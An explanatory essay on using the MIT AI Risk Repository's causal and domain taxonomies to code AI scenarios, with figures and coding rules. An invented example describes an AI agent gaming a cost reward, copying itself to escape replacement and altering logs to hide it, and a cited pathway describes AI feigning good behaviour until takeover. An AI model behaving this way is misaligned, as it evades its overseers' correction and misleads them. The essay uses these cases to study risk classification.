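# Coding AI Scenarios with the MIT AI Risk Repository's Causal and Domain Taxonomies

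## The repository, its taxonomies and what it means to code a scenario

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). A team centred on MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it by copying each risk from published lists and classifications of AI risks into a spreadsheet and sorting them in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether they are an expected outcome, and when they occur. The Domain Taxonomy sorts them by type of hazard or harm, such as discrimination, fraud or an AI system that pursues goals of its own.

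The team made these taxonomies to classify descriptions of single risks, often no longer than a line. People also write scenarios about the future of AI, which are narratives of how events might unfold over several steps and involve several actors. Someone who has collected thirty scenarios may want to know how they differ and which futures they leave out. The repository's taxonomies could be a convenient set of labels for that job. How well they suit it depends partly on how the team developed them and what it did with risks that fitted no category.

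### From 777 risks to 1,725

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Risk Repository*. It held 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Their searches and requests to experts turned up 17,288 unique articles. They screened 7,945 of these with a machine-learning tool that puts the likeliest candidates first, stopped once relevant records no longer appeared, read 91 in full and kept 43. A document qualified if it mainly proposed a new framework or classification of AI risks that applied across several sectors and places. They excluded work on a single industry, kind of risk or AI tool, and anything not in English. A published scenario would fail this test almost by definition, since it tells a story and proposes no classification. The repository's categories therefore came from lists of risks and have never had to fit a sequence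 of events.

The collection has since more than doubled. *Repository Update* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider programme to which the repository belongs, lists 13 more frameworks and about 300 more risks in December 2024, nine frameworks and about 600 risks in April 2025, and nine frameworks and about 200 risks in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, puts the total at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The updates match that framework total, but adding their risks to the first version's rounded 770 gives about 1,870, so the risk figures for single versions are rough. By March 2026 the Domain Taxonomy also had a twenty-fourth subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

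The nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed roughly 67 risks each, while the first 43 documents averaged about 18. A framework that divides its subject finely therefore carries as much weight in the repository's risk percentages as several that divide it coarsely. The team also reports the share of documents that mention each subdomain, which is a better guide to how widely a concern is held.

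The sources also vary in kind. The nine frameworks of December 2025 include a British government discussion paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a preprint that builds its categories from 499 reported incidents with generative AI, and a paper that models pathways to catastrophe for six risks. A "risk" in these documents can be an event, a weakness in a system, a condition of society or a topic heading. Slattery and colleagues found that only three of the first 43 documents defined the word. They took their own definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, under which an AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with the development or deployment of AI.

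The team calls the database "living". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a plan to update it every quarter in 2025, adding new frameworks and changing the definitions of risks, but the version history lists two releases for that year. Because the definitions may change, scenarios coded with different versions may not be comparable, so a researcher should use one version and name it.

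### The two taxonomies

| Taxonomy | Factor or domain | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human; AI; Other |
| Causal | Intent: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional; Unintentional; Other |
| Causal | Timing: when the risk occurs | Pre-deployment; Post-deployment; Other |
| Domain | 1 Discrimination & toxicity | 1.1 Unfair treatment or portrayal of groups; 1.2 Toxic content; 1.3 Worse performance for some groups |
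| Domain | 2 Privacy & security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy; 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Domain | 3 Misinformation | 3.1 False information; 3.2 Polluted information ecosystem and no shared reality |
| Domain | 4 Malicious actors & misuse | 4.1 Large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation of chosen targets |
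| Domain | 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Too much reliance on AI, or unsafe use of it; 5.2 Lost human agency |
| Domain | 6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6.1 Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits; 6.2 More inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 Lower economic and cultural value of human work; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 6.6 Environmental harm |
| Domain | 7 AI system safety, failures & limitations | 7.1 AI with goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Too little capability or robustness; 7.4 Opaque systems; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks |

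Under the single-code rule, the coder gives each risk one level for each causal factor and the one most relevant subdomain. If a causal factor is ambiguous or unspecified, or a risk fits two of its levels, the coder enters "Other". The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other", so the coder has to choose one subdomain even when a risk fits two.

The table keeps the numbers from Slattery and colleagues' paper but shortens most of the labels. On the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, the reverse of the paper's order. Two coders who work from different pages and record only the numbers could swap the two categories without noticing, so it is safer to record the names as well.

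### How the codes came about

Slattery and colleagues hoped to build one taxonomy but ended up with two because the published frameworks were of two kinds that they could not merge. Some frameworks cover how, when or why a risk emerges, with broad categories such as "diffusion of responsibility". Others list specific hazards and harms, such as noisy training data, but do not cover their causes. The specific items did not fit into the broad categories, and the broad categories were too loose to be of much use alone. The team therefore classified every risk in both ways, with a set of causes from one taxonomy and a place among the harms in the other.

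The team built both taxonomies by best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Christopher Carroll and colleagues set out in health research in 2011 and 2013. Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and code their material against it. They look for themes in the material that doesn't fit, then add a category, redefine one or rearrange the framework to include it. They code again, and stop when the framework can hold all the relevant material. The method is quicker than building categories from nothing, but the team acknowledges that the starting framework influences how the material is interpreted, and that ideas from authors who thought along other lines may be grouped with ideas unlike their own.

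The team based the Causal Taxonomy on Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), chosen because it was simple, comprehensive, widely cited and clearly defined. Yampolskiy classifies dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently, through changes that originate in the system itself). These combine into eight pathways, lettered A to H. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under Path B (on purpose, after deployment). Over three rounds of revision, the team split "how" into the separate codes for entity and intent.

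This ancestry is somewhat relevant to scenarios because Yampolskiy meant his scheme to cover whole courses of events, from an AI system designed to do harm to one that becomes dangerous by improving itself. That makes it closer to a story than most risk lists. But each of his "pathways" is a single cell in a grid, which specifies the conditions under which a danger arises but doesn't describe what happens next.

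The team started its domain taxonomy from Laura Weidinger and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), which has six areas of risk, from discrimination and hate speech to environmental and socioeconomic harms. It was among the most cited works in the review and had gone through several editions. Six of the seven domains in the table still reflect its structure. Because it was designed for language models, however, many risks in the database did not fit it. The most common of these were the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on the systems themselves, and competition or failures of governance. The team revised the taxonomy several times to include them, and the most visible result is the seventh domain, which would cover a story in which an AI system escapes human control.

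### Coding a risk "as presented"

The team recorded and coded each risk as its authors had presented it, without inferring what they might have meant. This rule comes from grounded theory, a social science tradition in which researchers draw their categories from the material and try not to impose their own interpretations. Five team members extracted the risks, along with their original names, descriptions and page numbers. Three coded them, with one reviewer per risk, and discussed cases when it seemed necessary. The paper reports no validation study of the codes.

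For example, one source states that external tools such as web interfaces "present trustworthiness and privacy issues to LLM-based applications" (an LLM is a large language model). The team coded the intent as "Other" because the source names no attacker, even though readers who know the field would probably assume that someone tampers with the tool. An attack would make the harm intentional, but a badly made tool could also leak data without anyone meaning harm.

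The codes therefore describe texts. When the repository counts more risks under "AI" than under "Human", the count reflects how framework writers assign responsibility in their sentences, not what causes harm in the world. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the counts from the 2024 launch and interpreted them as "it's the machine's fault". The counts cannot support that reading, because the same facts would be coded "AI" if a writer put "AI may discriminate" and "Human" if the writer put "developers may train AI on biased data".

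The rule against inferring intent also applies to scenarios, with one complication. Intent missing from a list of risks is usually an omission, but a storyteller may leave it unstated on purpose and let the reader work out from a character's conduct whether the disaster was planned. A coder who follows the rule strictly would then enter "Other" for a motive that every reader has understood. If coders are allowed to infer the motive, they may disagree about what it was.

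### Risks without a code

In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues gave causal codes to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks (86%) and domain codes to 1,506 (87%). The rest were too vague or too broad to code, or were not risks under the team's definition. For the causal taxonomy, they counted 136 entries as too vague and 87 as not risks. Adding the 1,480 coded risks gives 1,703, which leaves 22 entries unexplained. The 2024 version had a similar, smaller discrepancy. Its 668 coded risks, 65 entries without enough information and 43 outside the definition add up to 776, one short of the total.

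Other figures are inconsistent too. The supplement states that 65 of the 74 documents contain risks caused by humans and gives this as 85%, but the correct figure is 88%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture much, but anyone who needs an exact figure should take it from the tables, which list the codes document by document, and state which total the percentage refers to.

The share of risks that could be coded with the Causal Taxonomy has hardly changed. It was 86% of 777 risks in 2024 and 86% of 1,725 in 2026, after the repository had added 31 frameworks from governments, companies and universities. The coding problem therefore seems to be common to this kind of document rather than the result of a few badly written early papers, whose effect should have faded as the collection grew. Even in documents written to set out risks, about one entry in seven either gives a coder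 too little information or is not a risk. Two of the 74 documents contained nothing to code.

The uncoded entries are separate from those coded "Other". A risk coded "Other" for intent is among the 1,480, because a coder read it and found the intent unclear, unstated or mixed. The uncoded entries did not reach that stage. The distinction is worth keeping when coding stories, where the two problems would probably occur in different proportions. A twenty-page scenario is seldom too vague to code, because it shows people doing things at particular times. It is much more likely to contain too many codable things at once, which also leads to "Other" under the repository's rules.

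### Scenario, coding scheme, coding unit

A scenario is a narrative of how events involving AI might unfold, with several actors and steps. A forecast that gives the probability of an event by a given date is not a scenario in this sense, and neither is a repository entry such as "privacy risks", which has no actors or sequence of events.

A coding scheme is a fixed set of categories, with rules for assigning them, that turns text into comparable data. The rules matter as much as the categories, because coders can't apply "Human", "AI" and "Other" consistently without a rule for cases such as a person giving an order that an AI system carries out badly.

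The coding unit is the piece of text that receives one set of codes. In the repository, it is a risk category or subcategory as worded in its source framework. For a scenario, the unit can be either each event or the whole scenario. In an invented example, a company rushes an AI assistant for bank customers to market because a rival has announced one. Criminals find a way to make the assistant reveal account details, and they empty several thousand accounts. The regulator learns of it within days but has no power to withdraw the product. If the unit is the event, the story yields codes for competitive dynamics (6.4), for fraud or an attack on an AI system (4.3 or 2.2), and for governance failure (6.5). If the unit is the whole scenario, the single-code rule allows only one of these, and the others are not recorded. Neither choice is wrong, but two researchers who choose differently will produce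 different tables from the same stories.

### Why code scenarios, and why with a borrowed scheme

Scenarios are hard to compare because they differ in length, setting, vocabulary and mood, and a reader who finishes a dozen is left with impressions drawn disproportionately from the most vivid one. Coding turns each scenario into a row of a table, with the same columns for all. Readers can then count how many scenarios begin with a deliberate act, how many depend on a machine's own goals, or how many of those that involve weapons also involve a failure of government. They can also see which categories are empty, and these are candidates for new scenarios. Coverage is the share of a scheme's categories that contain at least one scenario from the set.

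The repository's makers had a similar use in mind for organisations. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech and one of the paper's authors, told ITPro that the team was starting with a "comprehensive checklist" so that it could notice if everyone attended to one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance. MIT's Sloan business school recommends that academics use the taxonomy to combine information from different studies and find gaps in what they know. The case for coding scenarios is much the same, with scenarios in place of studies.

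Researchers have already applied the approach to texts other than risk lists. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, to map over 1,000 AI governance documents to a common set of taxonomies. This is somewhat encouraging for coding scenarios, because laws and policies, like stories, are long and deal with many things at once. But they have no plot, and the project covered more than risk, with further taxonomies for actors, industry sectors, stages of the AI lifecycle, legislative status and the technical scope of the systems concerned.

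Using an existing scheme saves researchers the work of drawing up their own categories to fit the scenarios. Slattery and colleagues have already done the reading, written the definitions and made everything free to use online. A shared scheme also makes results easier to compare. MIT FutureTech's *MIT AI Risk Navigator*, an interactive tool, already connects to the repository through a shared taxonomy, and a set of scenarios under the same codes could be compared with the 1,725 risks to see where storytellers and risk analysts differ. The scheme also has some standing, since the International AI Safety Report cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative's resources, according to the Initiative.

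A better reason to use an outside scheme is that it can reveal gaps. If the researcher derives the categories from the thirty scenarios, every category will have at least one scenario that fits it, so none can be empty and coverage is automatically 100%. Only a scheme from outside the set can show that something is missing from it, and 74 frameworks by many different people are a fairly demanding standard.

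The taxonomies still have limits as a standard. The team revised them until they could classify the risks in the database, which contains only risks that existing frameworks list. An empty category can therefore point to a danger that risk analysts have named but storytellers have overlooked. A future that neither group has thought of has no category, so coding scenarios will not reveal that it is missing.

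## Entity and intent codes

Entity and intent, the first two codes of the Causal Taxonomy, each have two specific options and a third for everything else. The third option covers several different kinds of cases, and the definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal counts. Both problems arise more often in scenarios than in one-line risks, because scenarios usually show people and AI systems acting on each other.

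### The levels and the rule for mixed cases

| Code | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| Entity | Other | The risk arises from interaction between humans and AI, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
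| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| Intent | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent |

Slattery and colleagues give examples of these levels in their supplement. A risk belongs under "Human" when people choose poor training data, build a system to do harm, or use one improperly, and under "AI" when the system itself generates harmful content or disempowers people. A risk is intentional if someone programs an AI system to deceive, and unintentional if the system picks up a bias from incomplete training data.

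Coders enter "Other" for mixed cases. For example, one source warns that an AI system could infringe people's privacy through the data it collects, how it processes them or what it concludes from them. This could happen on purpose or by accident, so the team entered "Other" for intent. The rule ensures one entry per code, but "Other" doesn't show whether the coder found two causes or none.

The rule also conflicts somewhat with the supplement, which describes entity as whatever the source presents as the "main cause". If an engineer switches off a safety check to meet a deadline and an AI agent then deletes a hospital's records, one coder might decide that the agent's action was the main cause and enter "AI", while another might decide that the risk fits both levels and enter "Other". Both would be following the instructions, since the paper sets no threshold for how far one cause must outweigh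 another. The problem seldom arises with a single sentence, because its grammar usually makes one cause prominent, but a story can develop both at length.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Some of these difficulties come from the eight pathways the team started with. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), the preprint of the 2016 paper, classifies self-modification by the system ("independently") as an internal cause and the other three causes as external.

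| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A: someone designs the system to do harm or sabotages it during development | B: someone hacks a safe system or orders it to do harm |
| By mistake | C: bugs, badly weighted objectives, or goals misaligned with human values | D: undetected flaws, misread commands, or drives such as self-preservation |
| Environment | E: the system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as an alien radio signal | F: a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
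| Independently | G: a self-improving system develops goals of its own | H: a superhuman system discards its built-in friendliness, or feigns good behaviour until it can take over |

Yampolskiy thought the most important problem in AI safety was systems that people design to do harm. He thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely route to danger. A collection of scenarios could easily have the opposite emphasis, which the entity and intent codes would reveal.

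An AI system with harmful goals can appear in four of the eight cells. Misaligned goals are in C and D, a system that comes to pursue "its own goals" is in G, and one that hides its aims until it can seize power is in H. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems could go in several categories and listed each where he thought it was most likely to occur. The repository's team used "Other" instead, which avoids guessing about likelihood but keeps less information.

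To code risks with this grid, the team first split Yampolskiy's causes into two variables. "Cause" could be internal, external, both or unclear, and "intent" could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. The team coded pathways A and B as external and intentional, C and D as external and unintentional, E and F as external and environmental, and the independently dangerous systems in G and H as internal and unintentional. No pathway was coded as both internal and intentional, although a system that deliberately pursues its own goals seems to belong there.

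### Three rounds of revision

Slattery and colleagues list the changes they made after each trial. The list is useful to anyone planning to code scenarios because it shows where people who knew the scheme well had trouble with it.

In the first round, three authors coded a set of risks and found the code "cause" too broad, because intent and timing, which had their own codes, also seemed to be parts of a risk's cause. The coders had mostly been recording the main actor, so they renamed the code "actor". They also changed "unclear" to "ambiguous" because they thought placing "unclear" next to "unintentional" could lead to coding errors.

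Coders used the "environmental" level of intent whenever a risk had no actor, so it didn't describe intent. The team's example was that AI, because of its complexity, might have unexpected negative effects. This example has no actor, and an unexpected effect is already unintentional. The team therefore moved "environmental" to the actor code. The coders also wanted to separate "ambiguous" from "other", because a source that is vague about the cause is different from one that names a cause other than humans or AI. Their example of such a cause was aliens, which one paper mentions. That paper is probably Yampolskiy's, which includes an alien radio signal.

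The second round largely undid that separation. Two authors coded more risks and found that most of the clearly specified ones fitted one of two levels, such as human or AI. They therefore simplified every code to two main levels and an "Other" level, which took in mixed, ambiguous and environmental causes. This was reasonable for a database of short entries, where rare levels would have had few entries, but mixed cases may not be rare in scenarios.

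In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, because people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed "actor" to "entity". Two coders also found the definitions of intent underspecified. The team replaced the original definition of an intentional risk, which was the circular "due to intentional action", with the wording about expected outcomes.

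The new name dealt with only part of the expert's objection, because the definition still requires "a decision or action" by the AI system. Coders entered "AI" for 51% of the risks about lack of transparency (7.4) and 46% of those about environmental harm (6.6), although a model does not decide to be opaque or choose how much electricity a data centre uses. The team coded risks as their authors presented them, so an AI system could probably count as the cause without doing anything that resembles a decision. The "AI" level therefore includes systems' actions, failures and properties. Researchers looking for scenarios in which a machine acts on its own initiative need a further code.

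### Three definitions of "Other"

The published definitions of entity "Other" differ. The definition in the paper's table includes risks from interaction between humans and AI. The supplement reserves "Other" for cases where the main entity is ambiguous or is neither human nor AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has the broadest wording, "some other reason or ambiguous".

| What the source describes | Paper's table | Supplement | Website |
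|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an AI system cause the harm together | Included by name | Included only if this counts as ambiguous | Probably included |
| A cosmic ray corrupts the system | No clear place | Included | Included |
| The source does not identify a cause | Included | Included as ambiguous | Included as ambiguous |

The supplement's example is a source warning that the complex software toolchain behind a language model could bring threats to the model. Slattery and colleagues took this to mean that either humans or AI might exploit the toolchain, but the source doesn't specify which would be responsible. A harm for which humans and AI are both responsible is a different case, but it gets the same code.

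The paper describes the "Other" cases as ambiguous or explicitly interactional, and says the source frameworks rarely included a theory of such interactions. This suggests that most "Other" cases are ambiguous, but the published totals do not separate the two kinds. Someone coding scenarios can avoid this problem with little extra work by dividing "Other" into three codes, for a joint cause, a cause that is neither human nor AI, and an unspecified cause. They can still add the three together to compare their results with the repository.

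### Where the codes split

Across the whole database, AI is the most common entity, and intentional and unintentional risks are equally common. The table gives these totals and figures for some subdomains, taken from the paper's supplement. The paper's main text instead gives 21% for entity "Other" and, in one place, 37% for "Human".

| Risks | Human | AI | Entity "Other" | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent "Other" |
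|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coded risks | 38% | 42% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 1.2 Toxic content | 9% | 84% | 7% | 9% | 26% | 64% |
| 3.1 False information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 9% | 58% | 32% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation | 81% | 6% | 13% | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 26% | 24% | 50% | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 69% | 6% | 25% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
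| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 65% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 29% | 46% | 25% | 10% | 67% | 23% |
| 7.1 AI with conflicting goals | 8% | 74% | 18% | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 90% | 3% | 70% | 14% | 16% |

The entity and intent codes add little information about fraud, because humans intentionally cause most of the risks in subdomain 4.3. But the codes would make an exception, such as an AI agent that starts to defraud people without instructions, easy to spot in a table of coded scenarios.

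By contrast, half of the risks under loss of human agency have entity "Other", and 35% have "Other" for both entity and intent. This is partly because the subdomain's definition covers both people who delegate important decisions to AI and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. Delegation also involves two parties. If a town council gradually lets a planning system decide every application, the councillors hand over the power and the system exercises it, so a coder could defend naming either as the cause.

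Coders mostly agreed with the sources that humans were responsible for power centralization, but the risks divide almost evenly on intent. The supplement describes two kinds of scenario in this subdomain. In one, computing power and expertise cost so much that a few companies end up in control of the best systems, whether or not anyone planned it. In the other, a government uses its control of AI for censorship and surveillance. The entity code "Human" fits both scenarios, so the intent code is useful for distinguishing them, despite the nearly even split.

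Toxic content risks also tend to have a clear entity but an unclear intent. AI is the entity for 84% of them, but intent is coded as "Other" for 64%. Sources apparently typically state that a chatbot produces abuse without stating whether anyone intended it to.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that some subdomains may have mixed codes because the literature is more divided about these risks or because the risks are more complex. The examples point to a third explanation, which is that some subdomains group stories with different causes, and entity "Other" groups joint causes with missing ones. A set of scenarios could therefore produce the same mixed figures even if each story was clear about what happened.

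### Whose goal counts as intent

An intentional risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the definition does not specify whose goal. This omission hardly matters in a story about fraud, where the criminal both causes the harm and has the goal, but it matters a lot when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers.

The team's first version treated independently dangerous systems as unintentional, which implied that the intent code depended on the developers' goals. Coders who used the final version mostly coded such systems as intentional. Of the risks in subdomain 7.1, 51% are coded "AI" and "Intentional", and only 6% are coded "AI" and "Unintentional". For dangerous capabilities, the figures are 67% and 8%. The list of revisions doesn't include this reversal, but it may have followed from the new definition, since a system that makes and carries out plans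 can be said to expect their results, whatever its developers wanted.

In an invented case, a company trains an AI agent to buy electricity for its factories and rewards it for low reported costs. The agent learns to postpone recording some of the bills. Engineers then schedule a replacement. Because the new system would record the bills, the agent copies itself to a rented server and alters the logs to hide the copying. The developers intended none of this, but the agent's actions make sense as steps towards a goal, and the copying is what its plan was meant to achieve.

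| Reading of the case | Entity | Intent | Share of 7.1 risks with this pair of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted, and its goal counts | AI | Intentional | 51% |
| The agent acted, but the developers' goal counts | AI | Unintentional | 6% |
| The developers caused it by rewarding the wrong thing | Human | Unintentional | 4% |
| Both caused it, and their goals conflicted | Other | Other | 14% |

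The shares come from the repository, while the readings are only interpretations of this example. Each reading is defensible, and the third has some support in the definition of 7.1, which includes the possibility that humans may introduce misaligned behaviour during design and development. Without a further rule, four careful coders could put the same story in four different cells.

The simplest rule is that intent refers to the goal of the entity the coder chose. This fits most of the data for 7.1 and the paper's methods section, which describes intent in terms of "an entity pursuing a goal". The rule fails when the entity is "Other", because there is then no single entity whose goal intent could refer to. For example, 14% of the risks in the subdomain for large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (4.1) are coded as intentional with entity "Other", so the coders saw a purpose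 but did not attribute it to humans or AI alone.

Another drawback of the rule is that "Intentional" covers both a criminal who uses an AI system as a tool and an AI system that defies its developers. Reading the overall 35% as the share of deliberate human misuse would therefore overestimate misuse. The intent code makes sense only alongside the entity code, and a scenario table would benefit from a separate column for whether the developers intended the outcome. The electricity story would then be coded "AI", "Intentional" and "not intended by developers".

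People may also disagree about whether a system has gone wrong. Yampolskiy discusses two correctly built systems, one made by the Islamic State to enforce Sharia law and one made by the West to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's system malevolent. He lists these cases under mistakes, although both systems do what their designers wanted. Under the repository's definition they would be intentional, since the designers expected the outcome. The repository's wording works better here because coders can apply it without sharing anyone's view of what counts as a good result.

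### Expected, but not wanted

An outcome can be expected without being intended. A company that trains a large model knows that this will take a great deal of electricity and water. The environmental harm is therefore an expected outcome of pursuing its goal, which makes it intentional if the definition is read literally. Yet only 10% of the risks in 6.6 are coded as intentional, against 67% unintentional. Some of the sources may not have mentioned that anyone foresaw the harm. Coders may also have used the everyday meaning of "intentional", which excludes side effects that nobody wants. The supplement's description of unintentional risks as "unintended consequences" encourages that reading.

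This ambiguity will probably matter more in scenarios than in the repository, because characters in scenarios often foresee the harm. In a typical story about a race between AI companies, an executive reads a report that the new model is unsafe and releases it anyway, because a rival will launch within days. She expects that people may be harmed and hopes that they won't be. The harm is intentional if the test is whether she expected it, but unintentional if the test is whether she wanted it. The repository's risks about competitive dynamics are similarly divided, with 40% coded as intentional and 45% as unintentional.

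Neither test is obviously better. The literal test groups the reckless executive with the criminal, which seems harsh, but it separates her from an executive who had no warning. Under the everyday test, both executives get the same code, even though an ignored warning is often the point of such a story. A coding scheme for scenarios could use three levels instead of two: wanted, foreseen but unwanted, and unforeseen. A researcher who keeps the original two should at least decide which test applies before coding begins.

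The intent code may also depend on which outcome the coder considers. Suppose that the electricity agent's copy takes up so much capacity on the rented server that an ambulance service loses its dispatch system. The agent planned to copy itself, but its plan didn't involve ambulances, so the copying is intentional and the ambulance delays are unintentional. If coders record only "Intentional" or "Unintentional" without naming the event, nobody else can check their coding.

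### Causes shared by people and machines

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from interaction between the two. In support, they cite Nancy Leveson's book on system safety, *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system of people, machines and organisations. On this view, components that each work as designed can still interact in ways that cause an accident, so looking for the one part that failed can lead an investigator to the wrong remedy.

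Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients. The developer has tested it thoroughly on patients with complete medical records. The queue moves faster, so the managers employ fewer nurses. One night a patient arrives without records, the system ranks him too low, the only nurse on duty has too many patients to notice, and he dies. The system performed to its specification, the managers kept the hospital within its staffing rules, and the nurse followed procedure.

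A coder could enter "AI" because the system produced the ranking, or "Human" because the managers cut the staff. "Other" is more accurate than either if it includes interaction, but it is also the least informative. The hospital story would then have the same entity code as "AI becomes dangerous", the team's early example of an unclear cause. The scheme is a poor guide to how scenarios differ if it gives a carefully explained accident the same code as a vague warning.

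Slattery and colleagues suggest a practical use for the split between humans and AI. Regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards. This is sensible when one side is clearly the main cause. In the hospital, better training would not have given the nurse more time, and a technical standard would have to cover patients without records, whom nobody had thought to include in the tests. The most useful remedy might be a rule about staffing levels where such systems are used, and neither code would lead a regulator to it.

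When a scenario clearly has two entities, such as "managers" and "ranking system", it may be better to record both, with a note on how they interact. This breaks the single-code rule, but coders can still convert the result to the repository's format by entering "Other" for every scenario with two entities. They can't convert in the other direction without rereading the scenarios.

### "Other" in records of real incidents

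Reports of real incidents are more like scenarios than risk lists are, because they describe particular events and participants. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused or nearly caused harm, displays entity and intent codes with the definitions from the repository's supplement. The codes come from automated classification work by Simon Mylius.

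| Code | Level | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of repository risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 281 | 28% | 38% |
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% | 42% |
| Entity | Other | 8 | 1% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 416 | 42% | 35% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% | 35% |
| Intent | Other | 12 | 1% | 30% |

"Other" almost disappears, probably in part because much of the uncertainty in the repository concerns what might happen. A privacy risk could come about intentionally or by accident, but a particular leak, whether real or in a story, is one or the other. This suggests that coders would less often need "Other" for lack of information if they coded scenarios event by event.

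The automatic method could also be responsible, since a program may assign a definite level where a human coder would hesitate. These counts are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the reports' greater detail. Eight incidents out of 988 is implausibly low if joint causes are as common as Leveson's approach implies. It seems more likely that many incidents with a shared cause were coded as "AI" or "Human".

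Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, treat it as an open question whether risk taxonomies that were not designed for incidents can be adapted to them, since risks concern what might happen and incident records describe what already has. They also note that the incident database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Scenarios complicate the question because they concern the future, as risks do, but describe particular events, as incident reports do.

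In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compiled a dataset of AI incidents from news in several languages and removed "Other" altogether. They kept two levels for each causal code, including timing, which gives eight causal types. Their selection of reports makes this easier. To count as an incident, a report must identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, so reports too vague to name an actor are excluded before anyone codes the cause. Most scenarios would probably meet the same conditions. But selecting reports this way doesn't help with shared causes. A coder would have to put the hospital death under either "Human" or "AI", although the story does not justify choosing one with certainty.

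A less drastic alternative is to record how sure the coder is. Sidhu and colleagues describe another incident taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". A scenario coder could do the same and enter "AI, potential" when a story only hints that the AI was responsible. "Other" could then be reserved for cases in which people and AI systems are jointly responsible.

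## Timing codes

The third code of the Causal Taxonomy records when in an AI system's life a risk occurs. Its two main levels are before and after deployment, so the choice of code depends heavily on what "deployment" means. A coder also has to know which event to date, because a system's fault, its behaviour and the resulting harm can occur at different stages.

### What counts as deployment

Slattery and colleagues define a pre-deployment risk as one that occurs before deployment, such as a coding error that leaves a model vulnerable. A post-deployment risk occurs after the model has been trained and deployed, such as the misuse of a system already in service. "Other" is for risks that span both phases or have no clear time. It includes the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need, because the source doesn't tie these to a single stage. Another example is an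 entry that reads only "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which gives no timing.

The first draft of the scheme had separate levels, "Both" and "Unclear", for these two cases. Anyone coding scenarios should probably restore them, since a harm that continues through development and use is very different from one whose timing the writer didn't specify.

The timing code comes from Yampolskiy's pathways, but he did not define deployment. The team took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. This definition works well for a chatbot with a launch date but leaves some cases unclear. If a company invites a hundred outsiders to try an unfinished system, one coder might count them as end users and another as testers. A rule such as "first use by anyone outside the developer" would resolve such cases, though somewhat arbitrarily.

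### Where the codes fall

Of the coded risks, 62% are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment and 25% are "Other". Although pre-deployment risks are a small share of the total, 46 of the 74 documents include at least one, compared with 69 that include a post-deployment risk.

| Subdomain | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation | 0% | 94% | 6% |
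| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 16% | 61% | 23% |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 4% | 49% | 47% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| 7.1 AI with conflicting goals | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 40% | 28% | 33% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 20% | 25% | 55% |

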